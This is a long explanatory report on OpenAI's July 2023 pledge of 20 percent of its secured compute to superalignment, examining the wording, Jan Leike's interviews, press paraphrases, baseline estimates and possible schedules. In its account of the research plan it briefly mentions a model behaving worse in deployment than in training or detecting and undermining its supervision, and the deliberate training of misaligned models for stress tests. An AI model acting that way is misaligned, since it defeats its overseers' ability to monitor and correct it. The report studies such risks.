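# What OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute to superalignment meant, and whether it was broken

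## What did OpenAI promise in July 2023?

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, announced a new research group called the Superalignment team. The team's task was to find out how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. In the same announcement, OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20 percent of the computing capacity it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

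Within a year the pledge was in dispute. In May 2024 the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024), an article in *Fortune*, then reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI later said it had meant the capacity for safety work across the whole company. Whether OpenAI broke the pledge depends heavily on its exact wording. OpenAI made the pledge in two sentences of a short blog post, and those sentences do not quite match.

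### Compute

"Compute" means processing capacity. Most of it comes from graphics processing units, or GPUs, which are specialised chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Developers need compute to train a model, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well, and they need more to run the finished model each time a customer asks a question. Researchers studying a model also have to run it, and they often train several variants to see what changes. All of this takes more than chips, and in a letter on computing capacity for the US government, OpenAI counted data centres, energy infrastructure and technical operators as part of the supply.

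A company has limited compute, so promising some to one team leaves less for the others. A chip that is training the next product, for example, cannot run a safety experiment at the same time. According to Kahn, OpenAI gives each team a compute budget and reassesses it every quarter. Between those reviews, researchers can request extra capacity, which OpenAI calls "flex" compute.

### Superintelligence alignment

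In *Introducing Superalignment*, its announcement of 5 July 2023, OpenAI asked, "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?" Superintelligence alignment is the research that tries to answer this question. No such systems existed, and OpenAI wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive within the decade. It also wrote that superintelligence could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction.

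Superintelligence demands more than artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more familiar goal of companies like OpenAI. *AISN #14*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter published that month, explained that a generally intelligent system does well on a wide range of mental tasks, as people do. OpenAI said in a footnote that it chose the word "superintelligence" to stress a much higher level of capability. It was unsure how fast the technology would develop, so it aimed at the harder target.

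The company already had ways of making its models do what people wanted. In the best known, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge which of a model's answers are better, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model writes a program too long and intricate for any engineer to check, the engineer may approve code that only looks right, and training will reward the model for writing it.

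OpenAI expected this to happen with any system much smarter than its supervisors, and concluded that its existing techniques would not scale to superintelligence. It added in another footnote that a model might also behave less well in use than in training, or learn to detect the supervision and undermine it.

### The team and its plan

The team was led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, who had earlier worked at the AI company DeepMind. Sutskever made the problem his core research focus. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) described three lines of work at Leike's existing alignment team: training models with human feedback, to help people evaluate other models, and to do alignment research themselves. Most of that team moved into the new one, along with researchers from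 elsewhere in the company. OpenAI also advertised for machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment. The team had about 25 members left when OpenAI disbanded it, by Kahn's count.

The superalignment team's goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years." OpenAI called this incredibly ambitious and did not guarantee success. It also set itself a fairly strict test for a solution, since the team would have to convince the wider machine learning and safety community with evidence and arguments.

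The team planned to first build what OpenAI called a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, rather than solve the whole problem themselves. OpenAI would then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work and align superintelligence step by step with the help of such systems. The plan depended on whether people could trust the first automated researcher, and OpenAI divided the task of making it trustworthy into three parts.

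The first was a training method that would still work on tasks too hard for people to judge. One idea was scalable oversight, in which AI systems help evaluate the output of other AI systems. Another was to study generalisation, or how a model trained on supervised tasks behaves on tasks nobody can supervise. In December 2023 the team published a related experiment that used a weaker model in place of the human supervisor. Kahn writes that this model succeeded in controlling a more powerful one.

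The second part was to check the resulting system by automating the search for bad behaviour and for problems in the model's internal workings that its behaviour might not reveal. The third was to stress-test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models, ones that do not follow their developers' intent, and seeing whether the team's techniques detected the worst of them.

The plan would use compute in several ways. Oversight by AI means running a second model to judge the first. An automated search for bad behaviour means running a model repeatedly on different inputs. The stress test means training models that no customer will use. If the automated researcher worked, compute would also take over much of the role that staff play in an ordinary laboratory, since OpenAI could double its research by running twice as many copies, as long as it had the chips. This may be why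 OpenAI stated its commitment in compute rather than in money or posts, though the announcement did not explain the choice.

### The two versions of the pledge

OpenAI stated the pledge twice in the announcement. It first wrote, in the introduction, that to solve the problem within four years it was starting a new team led by Sutskever and Leike, and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort." Because "this effort" comes right after the mention of the team, a reader who stopped there would probably conclude that the compute was for the team. The phrase could also refer to the attempt to solve the problem, whoever took part in it.

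The second statement comes further down, under the heading "The new team". OpenAI described the purpose there as "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and the amount as "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In the next sentence it called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but added that "we expect many teams to contribute", from developing new methods to deploying them. On this version, the compute goes to a problem that many teams work on, with the new team taking the leading part in the research.

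The two statements also differ on the four years. In the introduction, OpenAI set four years as the deadline for solving the problem and gave no period for dedicating the compute, whereas in the body it said it would dedicate the compute over four years.

In both versions, the amount is a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date". The baseline is therefore fixed at the compute it had secured by 5 July 2023.

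Near the end of the announcement, OpenAI wrote that the new team's work was "in addition to existing work at OpenAI" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT and on other risks, including misuse, economic disruption, disinformation, bias and discrimination, and addiction and overreliance. This bears on what the pledge covered because it distinguished superintelligence alignment from the rest of OpenAI's safety work. However, the sentence described the team's work and did not mention compute.

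### Chronology

- 5 July 2023: OpenAI announced the Superalignment team and made the pledge.
- 17 November 2023: The board of the non-profit that governed OpenAI removed Sam Altman as chief executive. It stated, in the notice that OpenAI (2023) published, that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Sutskever was a board member, and Kahn reports that he voted for the removal and later said he regretted his part in it.
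- 22 November 2023: OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, as Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, reported.
- 29 November 2023: Altman formally resumed his post, according to Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*. In his message to staff, which OpenAI published, Altman wrote that Sutskever would leave the board and that the two sides were discussing how he could continue his work at the company. Kahn's sources say that Sutskever had no role in directing the Superalignment team from then on.
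- 14 May 2024: OpenAI (2024) announced that Sutskever was leaving. Leike posted "I resigned" the same day, as Fortune (2024) reported.
- 17 May 2024: Leike, in a post that Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reproduced, gave the previous day as his last in the job. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, set out his public reasons: he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities, and he thought safety had lost out to products. Bloomberg reported that day that OpenAI had dissolved the team. The company told Wired that other research efforts would absorb its work, according to Quartz.
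- 22 July 2024: Five US senators wrote to Altman. Their first question, in the letter from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), was whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to "research on AI safety".
- 31 July 2024: Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reported. Altman wrote the next day, in a post that NDTV reproduced, that the commitment was to safety efforts "across the entire company".
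- 5 July 2027: The four years end.

### What the wording left open

The team lasted about ten months of a 48-month period that, as of October 2026, still has about nine months left. The dates alone therefore do not show whether OpenAI kept its promise, and the announcement is unclear on several points that would help answer the question.

The pledge left unclear which compute OpenAI meant. OpenAI gave no figure for what it had "secured to date", in chips, dollars or any other unit. It also didn't say whether "secured" covered only machines already running in July 2023 or also capacity it had contracted to receive later.

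The schedule is just as uncertain, and the total amount of compute depends on it. OpenAI might have meant that a fifth of the baseline would be used on the problem throughout the four years, or that it would provide a fixed total, either a little at a time or mostly at the end. The announcement contains no yearly amounts or interim targets.

The pledge can be read as promising compute to the Superalignment team, to everyone at OpenAI who worked on superintelligence alignment, or to everyone at OpenAI who worked on safety of any kind. The phrase "this effort" fits the first reading most easily, and the expectation that many teams would contribute fits the second. OpenAI gave the senators the third reading.

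Finally, OpenAI did not describe how anyone would get the compute. Kahn reports that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. If the pledge gave the team a right to its share on request, each refusal while the team was still below that share counts against OpenAI. But OpenAI could refuse a request in 2024 and still have time to deliver if it promised only that a certain amount would reach the work by July 2027.

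## How was the pledge explained and understood in 2023?

Jan Leike explained the pledge in two long podcast interviews in the weeks after OpenAI announced it. He said the total from which the 20 percent was calculated included compute OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, and the pledged share was for the problem of superintelligence alignment, whichever team worked on it. He gave no schedule. Several news outlets and newsletters described a larger promise than the one OpenAI had made, mostly because they left out the words "to date".

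### Leike's two interviews

The first interview, Filan's (2023) *24*, came out on 27 July as an episode of AXRP, a podcast about research on risks from AI. The second, with Rob Wiblin of the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, followed on 7 August. Leike had written the announcement with Sutskever, so he could explain what they meant by it.

Both interviewers asked Leike about the 20 percent, and he gave them nearly the same definition. He said "compute secured to date" meant everything OpenAI then had access to plus everything it had ordered. If OpenAI had 60 units of compute running in July 2023 and another 40 on order, for example, the pledge would come to 20 units, rather than the 12 it would be if only running compute counted. Leike did not give the real figures, but he told both interviewers that it was a lot of compute.

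Leike was less definite about compute that OpenAI might buy later. When Filan asked whether the company would keep roughly the same proportion as it added capacity, Leike said that depended on how things went. Wiblin passed on a question from a sceptical listener, who wondered whether OpenAI's investment in making its models more capable was growing much faster than its investment in alignment. He added that some people had already noticed that OpenAI's compute was growing every year, so a fifth of the July 2023 amount might end up small next to the company's later total.

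Leike did not dispute this. He replied that the pledge should be compared with other investments in alignment, and that it was much more than three times what OpenAI had been investing. If so, OpenAI could hardly have met the pledge by counting the compute its alignment researchers were already using.

Leike also told Filan why OpenAI had chosen 20 percent. The company wanted a number large enough to show that it was serious, but a much larger one would have made people question whether OpenAI could deliver it, since training new state-of-the-art models also takes a great deal of compute. This reasoning only makes sense if Leike expected the pledge to use capacity that OpenAI would otherwise have spent on something else.

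#### Who would use the compute

When Leike summarised the pledge for Filan, he began with the announcement's ambiguous phrase "this effort", then rephrased it as "the effort of aligning superintelligence". He may only have been tidying up his sentence, but he distinguished the problem from the team more fully in the other interview.

Wiblin suggested that a team built from scratch with this much compute might have an extremely high amount per member. The team had about 20 people at the time, and Leike thought it would probably stay below 100 for all four years. But he rejected the per-person calculation, because the compute was for solving the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, his team might develop a method, and another team that was good at running things at scale might then take it over and use much of the compute.

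Leike still meant something narrower than AI safety in general. He told Wiblin that OpenAI had to keep protecting its current models against misuse and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, but he described this as part of the work on the ChatGPT product. His own project was about alignment problems "that we don't really have yet". In the other interview he said that aligning current models had become a large effort spread over many teams, with probably more than a hundred people involved. He did not say outright that their compute fell outside the 20 percent, but he probably would not have counted it, because he defined the pledge in terms of future problems and described the product work separately.

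#### When it would arrive, and whether there would be more

Neither definition came with a schedule, but Leike expected his team to need most of the compute later. He told Filan that the team wanted to have a good idea of the right techniques within two years and to have mostly finished the automated alignment researcher within three. He told Wiblin that none of the team's methods was ready to run at scale yet, but that once an automated researcher existed, it would clearly make sense to use an enormous amount of compute to run it.

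This fits a schedule in which most of the compute arrives near the end of the four years, but it also fits one in which OpenAI made the whole amount available at once and the team used little of it at first. Leike's description of what the commitment meant to his team fits the second better. The team was betting that it could turn compute into progress on alignment, and he told Filan that the commitment "tells us, 'Yes, there will be compute to do this'". He may not have known the schedule, because a source later told Fortune (2024) that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate or time the 20 percent.

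Leike was optimistic about getting more than the pledged amount. He told Filan that the team might need much less than 20 percent, or might need a lot more and "have to go back and ask". He told Wiblin he was pretty confident that the team would get more compute if it had a good plan for using it. In both answers, he spoke of the 20 percent as already granted and expected to have to argue for anything beyond it. He did not discuss what would happen if OpenAI turned down a request before the team had reached 20 percent.

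#### How much Leike's account can settle

Leike's answers are strong evidence of what the pledge was supposed to mean. He was one of its two authors, and he gave both interviews within about a month of the announcement, before anyone was accusing OpenAI of breaking it. He was also trying to hire researchers, which gave him a reason to make the compute sound plentiful and may have made him sound more confident about getting more. But his answer that other teams might spend much of the compute is easier to trust, because it made his own team's position sound weaker.

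However, one employee's explanation on a podcast does not bind the company. The announcement does not define "secured", and Leike's remark about going back to ask for more shows that he did not control OpenAI's chips. Someone at OpenAI with authority over the compute could have understood the pledge differently.

No second account from inside the company has come to light from 2023. Sutskever signed the announcement, and OpenAI credited Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team, as a contributor. There is no known statement that year from either man, or from Altman, on the baseline, the schedule, the recipient or the chance of getting more compute. Leike's shorter public comments add little. In his Twitter thread about the new team, he wrote that OpenAI was committing 20 percent of "its compute to date", which agrees with the interviews, and he invited researchers to help work out how best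 to use it. His replies to other researchers on the forum LessWrong dealt with training methods.

### How outsiders described the pledge

Engadget's *OpenAI is forming a team to rein in superintelligent AI* paraphrased the pledge most carefully, reporting that OpenAI would dedicate 20 percent of its "currently secured compute power" to the initiative. It omitted the four-year period but kept the baseline fixed at what OpenAI had in July 2023.

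A Reuters story dropped the words "to date" from OpenAI's phrase "the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", which made the pledge seem larger. "To date" limits the pledge to compute OpenAI already had, so the four years can only be the period over which OpenAI would dedicate it. In the version that ran as South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT maker’s mission to prevent AI from ‘going rogue’*, OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute power "it has secured over the next four years". The natural reading is that OpenAI had promised a fifth of everything it would acquire by 2027, although a careful reader could still work out the original meaning, since "has secured" can't refer to the future. The newspaper's headline was broader still, with the project set to "eat up a fifth of OpenAI's compute power".

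Inquirer's *ChatGPT-maker says it is doubling down on preventing AI from 'going rogue'* contained the same sentence. This spread the error to more readers, but it doesn't show that a second journalist misread the announcement.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI forms research team to tackle dangers of AI ‘superintelligence’* (2023), published on the day of the announcement, unambiguously but wrongly reported that the team would receive 20 percent of the computing infrastructure "that will be available to OpenAI in the next four years". It then immediately mentioned the billions of dollars' worth of cloud computing that Microsoft had reportedly provided, and a report that Microsoft might spend billions more on renting infrastructure for OpenAI. A reader would reasonably have concluded that the team would get a fifth of that computing as well.

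Other writers gave no date. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". In an opinion piece for The Information, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira wrote that OpenAI would dedicate 20 percent of its compute resources to the team. On the day of the announcement, 20 percent of OpenAI's compute was about the same amount as the actual pledge, or slightly less if machines on order were not counted. It would be a much bigger promise if it meant a lasting share of a growing total. The newsletter encouraged that reading by placing the 20 percent next to a suggestion from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI companies should put about half of their resources into safety research. Hinton's figure was a share of all a company's resources, so the two percentages are comparable only if OpenAI's was also a share of its total.

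An example shows how far apart these versions are. Suppose the baseline was 100 units and OpenAI's secured compute doubled every year, reaching 1,600 units in July 2027. The growth rate is invented, but any fast growth gives a similar pattern.

| Source | 20 percent of what | For whom | Units by July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compute secured by 5 July 2023 | The problem, with many teams contributing | 20 |
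| Engadget | Compute "currently secured" | The initiative | 20 |
| South China Morning Post | Compute secured during the next four years, on the natural reading | The problem | 300 |
| SiliconANGLE | Compute available over the next four years | The team | 320 |
| Center for AI Safety | "OpenAI's compute" | The team | 20, or 320 as a lasting share |
| The Information | OpenAI's "compute resources" | The team | 20, or 320 as a lasting share |

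On these numbers, the largest version of the pledge is 16 times the size of the one OpenAI made. By 2027, the actual pledge would amount to just over 1 percent of the company's compute. These totals are the same whether the compute was for the superalignment team or for the problem it was working on. But work by other groups at OpenAI could count towards the 20 units only if the compute was for the problem.

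Paraphrases like these are weak evidence of what OpenAI had committed to, since its exact words were public. Some of the loose ones may not have been misreadings. Wiblin introduced his episode by saying that the project would get 20 percent of OpenAI's "computational resources". A few minutes later he read out the original sentence, including "to date", and asked Leike about the difference his introduction had left out. He clearly understood the pledge and had been using shorthand.

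People who saw only the short form had no way of knowing that, and their understanding is a better guide to what the public thought OpenAI had promised. Many probably believed that a fifth of the company's compute was going to one safety team. None of these paraphrases understated the promise, so OpenAI's reputation stood to gain from the mistakes. The company is not known to have corrected them in 2023. Leike did explain the baseline and the recipient correctly, but in a long technical interview. The Foresight Institute, which published a recording of Leike's talk *Super Intelligent Alignment @ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*, still summarised the pledge as 20 percent of OpenAI's compute resources. In 2024, after Leike had resigned, Time described it as 20 percent of the company's "total computing resources".

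## Which compute was the 20 percent a share of?

The 20 percent was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount did not grow as the company acquired more. "Secured" probably included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. OpenAI never published how much compute it had secured, but its later disclosures suggest that 20 percent of it was equivalent to roughly 20,000 of Nvidia's best AI chips of the time. The true figure could be half or twice that.

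### A fixed stock or a running share

Some people have understood the pledge as a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, so later purchases would not add to it. Others have understood it as a fifth of whatever compute OpenAI had at any given time, so the amount promised would grow with every new data centre.

The wording supports reading the pledge as a share of a fixed stock of compute. "To date" limits the pledge to compute OpenAI had already secured, and OpenAI would have had no reason to include those words in both statements of the pledge if it also meant future compute. The four years are the period for dedicating that compute, so they do not add later compute to the total.

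OpenAI used this base too when it answered the senators in July 2024, writing that it had committed "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured". "At least" makes 20 percent a minimum, but "had secured" still refers to the compute of July 2023. People who thought OpenAI had broken its promise used the same base. Kahn compared the team's allocation with 20 percent of "secured compute as of July 2023", although a running share would have made the shortfall look worse.

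A running share would arguably have better suited the pledge's purpose of learning how to control systems far more capable than those of 2023. Larger models generally take more compute to train and run, so a fixed amount allows fewer experiments on each new generation. However, Leike said that keeping the same proportion depended on how things went, which suggests that the pledge did not require it.

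### How growth shrinks a fixed stock

Take again the example in which the baseline is 100 units and OpenAI's capacity doubles every year. The two bases move apart like this:

| July | OpenAI's total (units) | Fixed stock (units) | Fixed stock as share of total | Running share (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20 |
| 2024 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 40 |
| 2025 | 400 | 20 | 5% | 80 |
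| 2026 | 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 160 |
| 2027 | 1,600 | 20 | 1.25% | 320 |

OpenAI actually grew faster than this. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave the company's computing capacity, measured by the electricity its data centres can draw, as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Capacity therefore roughly tripled each year. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, which was about 7 percent of capacity in 2024 and 2 percent in 2025.

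The share will probably be much smaller when the four years end. The research institute Epoch AI reported in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 was "low double-digit" gigawatts. Epoch used 12 gigawatts at the end of that year as an example. The same 0.04 gigawatts would then be about a third of 1 percent of the total. A running share of 20 percent would be 2.4 gigawatts, more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025.

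These percentages are approximate because Friar's series starts at the end of 2023 and leaves out compute on order. OpenAI's compute grew so fast, though, that a moderate error in the starting point doesn't change the pattern. A fixed pledge became a smaller fraction of that compute every year, whereas a running share would have remained a fifth.

### What "secured" covered

"Secured" cannot have meant "owned", because the baseline would then have been close to zero. Epoch AI found that OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI compute even in 2024, when Microsoft owned the data centres OpenAI used. Friar wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI had relied on a single provider three years earlier.

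The narrowest plausible meaning is the rented chips that OpenAI was already using in July 2023. A wider one adds capacity that Microsoft had reserved for OpenAI but not yet handed over, and the widest also includes chips under contract for later delivery. For example, if OpenAI had 60 units in use, 15 reserved and 25 under contract, the pledge would be 12 units under the narrowest meaning, 15 under the wider one and 20 under the widest.

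Leike's definition, everything OpenAI had access to plus everything it had ordered, matches the widest of these. It also fits how Friar, the company's finance chief, uses the word "secure". She wrote that "securing world-class compute requires commitments made years in advance", which suggests that a company secures compute when it signs for it, well before the machines are running. This is only modest support, because she was writing two and a half years after the pledge and did not mention it. Kahn, however, described the promise as a fifth of OpenAI's "then-available computing resources", which sounds like compute in use, though he may have been paraphrasing.

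The difference could have been large in the summer of 2023. Chips take time to install, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that they are first used about six weeks to six months after they are sold. Microsoft was also receiving many new chips. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an estimate that it got 150,000 H100s that year, which were then Nvidia's most advanced AI chips. It is not publicly known how many of them Microsoft had promised to OpenAI by July.

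Even the widest meaning needs a limit, and a later OpenAI memo shows how much that limit can matter. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes the memo, in which OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for 2025 and wrote that it had "identified" over 8 gigawatts and was planning for 30 by 2030. A fifth of these amounts would be about 0.4, 1.6 and 6 gigawatts. Leike's definition would exclude planned capacity, and it would include "identified" capacity only if OpenAI had ordered it. OpenAI has not explained where it set this limit in July 2023.

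### Chips, power, operations or dollars

OpenAI did not give a unit for the pledge either. It could have measured the share in chips, chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they are available), operations (the calculations the chips perform), or money spent on renting the chips.

Some of these units describe a capacity and others a quantity that runs out. If OpenAI promised 20 chips, researchers could use all 20 for as long as the promise lasted. If it promised 20,000 chip-hours, they could use 20 chips for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, before running out. Converting between the two requires knowing how long OpenAI meant to provide the chips.

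The ratios between these units also change as hardware improves, because newer chips do more calculations than older ones for the same electricity or rent. Researchers therefore often convert a mixed collection of chips into "H100-equivalents". In Epoch AI's version, a chip that can perform twice as many simple operations per second as an H100 counts as two.

Suppose that OpenAI's pledge came to 20 H100s in 2023, and that it wanted to deliver the same amount in 2025 using the GB200, a later Nvidia chip. Epoch AI counts one GB200 as 2.53 H100s. It estimates that a GB200 needs 2,090 watts in a data centre, compared with 1,453 for an H100. It also cites hourly rents of about $3 for an H100 in 2023 and $3.30 for a GB200 in August 2025. The number of new chips OpenAI would owe depends on what it had promised to keep the same:

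| What stays the same | GB200s owed in 2025 | Worth in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 20 | 51 |
| Rent in dollars | 18 | 46 |
| Electrical power | 14 | 35 |
| Operations per second | 8 | 20 |

After only two years, the same promise is two and a half times as large in one unit as in another. The row for dollars is the least reliable, since the two rents probably come from contracts of different lengths. Rents can also rise. Epoch AI reported an increase of about 30 percent in 2026, after which a promise in dollars would have bought less compute.

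Even within a single year, a count of chips can mislead because it depends on which chip is used as the unit. Willison (2024) quoted a press report that OpenAI was renting a Microsoft cluster equivalent to 350,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. An A100 performs about a third as many operations per second as an H100, so the cluster was equivalent to about 110,000 H100s.

Operations per second are probably the most natural unit for the pledge, because "compute" usually means processing capacity. This is also the least demanding unit for OpenAI, which could then have delivered the promised amount in 2025 with fewer than half as many chips. But OpenAI's staff may have thought in terms of GPUs, since Kahn's sources said the team requested access to GPUs.

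### How large the baseline was

OpenAI's closest published figure is the 0.2 gigawatts for the end of 2023. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), converted OpenAI's power figures into computing power and estimated that the company had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Computing power roughly quadrupled each year while electrical power tripled, because newer chips were more efficient.

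A fifth of 103,000 is about 21,000 H100s. Renting that many for a year at $3 an hour each would have cost about $540 million. OpenAI was a very large customer and may have paid less. At $1.50 an hour, the low end of the range Epoch AI used when it estimated the cost of training one of OpenAI's 2024 models, the total would have been about $270 million. Epoch AI put OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024 at about $6.8 billion, so a year of the pledged compute would have cost 4 to 8 percent of that.

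The estimate has several weak points:

- **Rounding.** OpenAI seems to have rounded its figures to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, so 0.2 could stand for anything from 0.15 to 0.25. This alone moves the pledge between about 15,000 and 26,000 H100s.
- **What the power figure includes.** Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was most likely counting only the electricity for computing equipment, but gives a 10 percent chance that the figure also covers cooling and the rest of the building. In that case the compute could be up to about 30 percent lower, by Epoch AI's estimate.
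- **Microsoft's own services.** Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and the published figures probably leave this out. It could add roughly 25 percent. But OpenAI could not move those chips to research, so it would be odd to call them compute that OpenAI had secured.
- **The method.** Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its reported spending on cloud services. The result for the end of 2024 was about a third higher than the one based on power, and for the end of 2025 the two nearly matched. It gave no such check for 2023.

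The date is a bigger problem than any of these, because the pledge refers to July 2023 and Epoch's series starts in December. If OpenAI's computing power was already quadrupling every year, it would have had only about half as much in July as in December, and a fifth of that would be roughly 10,000 H100s. No published figure confirms that rate for 2023. Counting compute on order raises the estimate, since some of what OpenAI was using in December was probably on order in July, and it may also have ordered chips for 2024. About 20,000 H100s is therefore a reasonable middle estimate on Leike's definition, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

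The pledge was also larger relative to OpenAI's research than "20 percent" suggests, because the baseline included the chips that served customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, including $5 billion on research and training. If the split was similar in July 2023, a fifth of all compute was about 27 percent of the compute for research and training.

The report that Willison quoted would make the contrast much sharper. It said that about 290,000 of the cluster's 350,000 chips were used for ChatGPT, which left 60,000 for everything else, fewer than the 70,000 that would make up a fifth of the cluster. But the cluster was probably only part of OpenAI's compute. Epoch's estimates imply that the company had the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s by the middle of 2024, nearly twice the cluster's computing power.

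### Did OpenAI let people misread the base?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI companies' safety practices, complained in August 2024 that most people thought OpenAI had promised 20 percent of its compute, when it had promised 20 percent of what it had secured by July 2023. He partly blamed OpenAI for making a confusing announcement and not clearing up the mistake.

Nobody appears to have surveyed what people believed, so it is hard to prove what most of them thought. But loose descriptions of the pledge were common in 2023 and continued in 2024. Even Kahn's article, which quotes the pledge in full, has a headline about "20% of its computing power".

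Stein-Perlman is less convincing when he blames the announcement. The word order of its second statement is awkward, as the South China Morning Post's garbled version shows, but "to date" is not an obscure phrase. Leike's interviews also show that people at OpenAI were not hiding which compute the 20 percent was a share of.

Stein-Perlman has a better case on OpenAI's failure to correct the mistake, and his best evidence is its reply to the senators. They had asked about 20 percent of the company's computing resources, without giving a date. OpenAI's answer referred to "the computing resources we had secured" and a "multi-year period". He called this close to the most misleading way to describe a commitment that covered only compute secured by July 2023. He exaggerates, because the sentence is accurate and includes both the date of the promise and the past tense. But a senator who already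 misunderstood the pledge could easily have missed the difference, and OpenAI could have made it clear with one more sentence.

OpenAI could also have published the number. It may have had commercial reasons to keep its capacity secret in 2023, but those evidently no longer applied when Friar released the year-end figures in a post arguing that OpenAI's revenue had grown in step with its compute. She did not give the July 2023 baseline, so nobody outside the company can calculate exactly how much compute OpenAI had promised.

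## When was the compute due?

OpenAI gave the pledge an end date of July 2027 but no schedule. The schedules that people have suggested differ in timing, and the amount of compute they would provide varies by a factor of four. The wording best fits a schedule that keeps a fifth of the baseline available throughout the four years. But OpenAI's research plan called for much heavier use near the end, and the announcement doesn't rule out a slow start.

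According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never gave the team clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. The source gave examples of what it could have meant, which were "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. There is no sign that OpenAI ever presented these options to the team. Kahn attributes the point to only one person, but it fits Leike's interviews, in which he gave milestones for the research and none for the compute.

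### Three schedules and two totals

Comparing the schedules requires a measure that combines capacity with time. A unit-year is one unit of computing capacity used for one year, or two units used for six months. If the baseline is again 100 units, it provides 100 unit-years in one year and 400 in four years.

The table shows how much compute each schedule would deliver. The back-loaded schedule has 1, 2 and 2 units in the first three years, an interpretation of "1% or 2%", and the remaining 15 in the fourth. The last column assumes that compute arrives evenly within each year.

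| Schedule | Units in years 1, 2, 3, 4 | Total unit-years | Share of baseline's four-year output | Unit-years by 17 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent a year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 20% | 17.4 |
| 5 percent a year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 5% | 4.3 |
| Back-loaded | 1, 2, 2, 15 | 20 | 5% | 0.9 |

Only the schedule of 20 percent a year delivers a fifth of what the baseline could produce in four years; the 5 percent and back-loaded schedules each deliver a fifth of what it could produce in one year.

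The gap between the schedules was widest early on. News that the team had been disbanded broke on 17 May 2024, 0.87 years after the pledge. By then, the team and anyone else working on the problem should have had 17.4 unit-years of compute on the most generous schedule and less than 1 on the least generous.

If the pledged fifth was about 20,000 H100s, OpenAI would have owed 20,000 H100s for four years, 5,000 for four years, or 1,000 in the first year and 15,000 in the last, depending on how the pledge is read. At the 2023 rent of $3 an hour per H100, the first schedule would cost about $2.1 billion, four times as much as the second.

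A fourth possibility, which Kahn's source did not spell out, is that "5% a year" meant OpenAI would add 5 units every year and leave the earlier ones in place. The work would then have 5 units in the first year, 10 in the second, 15 in the third and 20 in the fourth, or 50 unit-years altogether. In May 2024 this would have looked the same as the flat 5 percent schedule.

### What the wording supports

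In the longer version of the pledge, OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating the compute "over the next four years". "Over" can mean "throughout" or "in the course of", and which one a reader picks depends on whether compute is more like space or money. If a university dedicates 20 percent of its laboratory space to cancer research over four years, the researchers expect to have those rooms the whole time, but if it dedicates 20 percent of its savings, they expect a fixed sum paid in instalments.

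Compute can be counted in chips, which can be used continuously, or in chip-hours, which are used up. "The compute we've secured" sounds more like chips, and Leike's definition also refers to chips, both in use and on order. On this reading, the pledge comes to 80 unit-years if the chips are available from the start.

Another problem with the reading that gives 20 unit-years is that it takes a fifth of the baseline's output in one year, and OpenAI never mentioned a year as the period for measuring output. If the period were a quarter, which is how OpenAI budgets its compute, the pledge would come to only 5 unit-years, and if it were a month, less than 2. A reader who treats the pledge as a fixed quantity therefore has to choose a period that the announcement doesn't specify.

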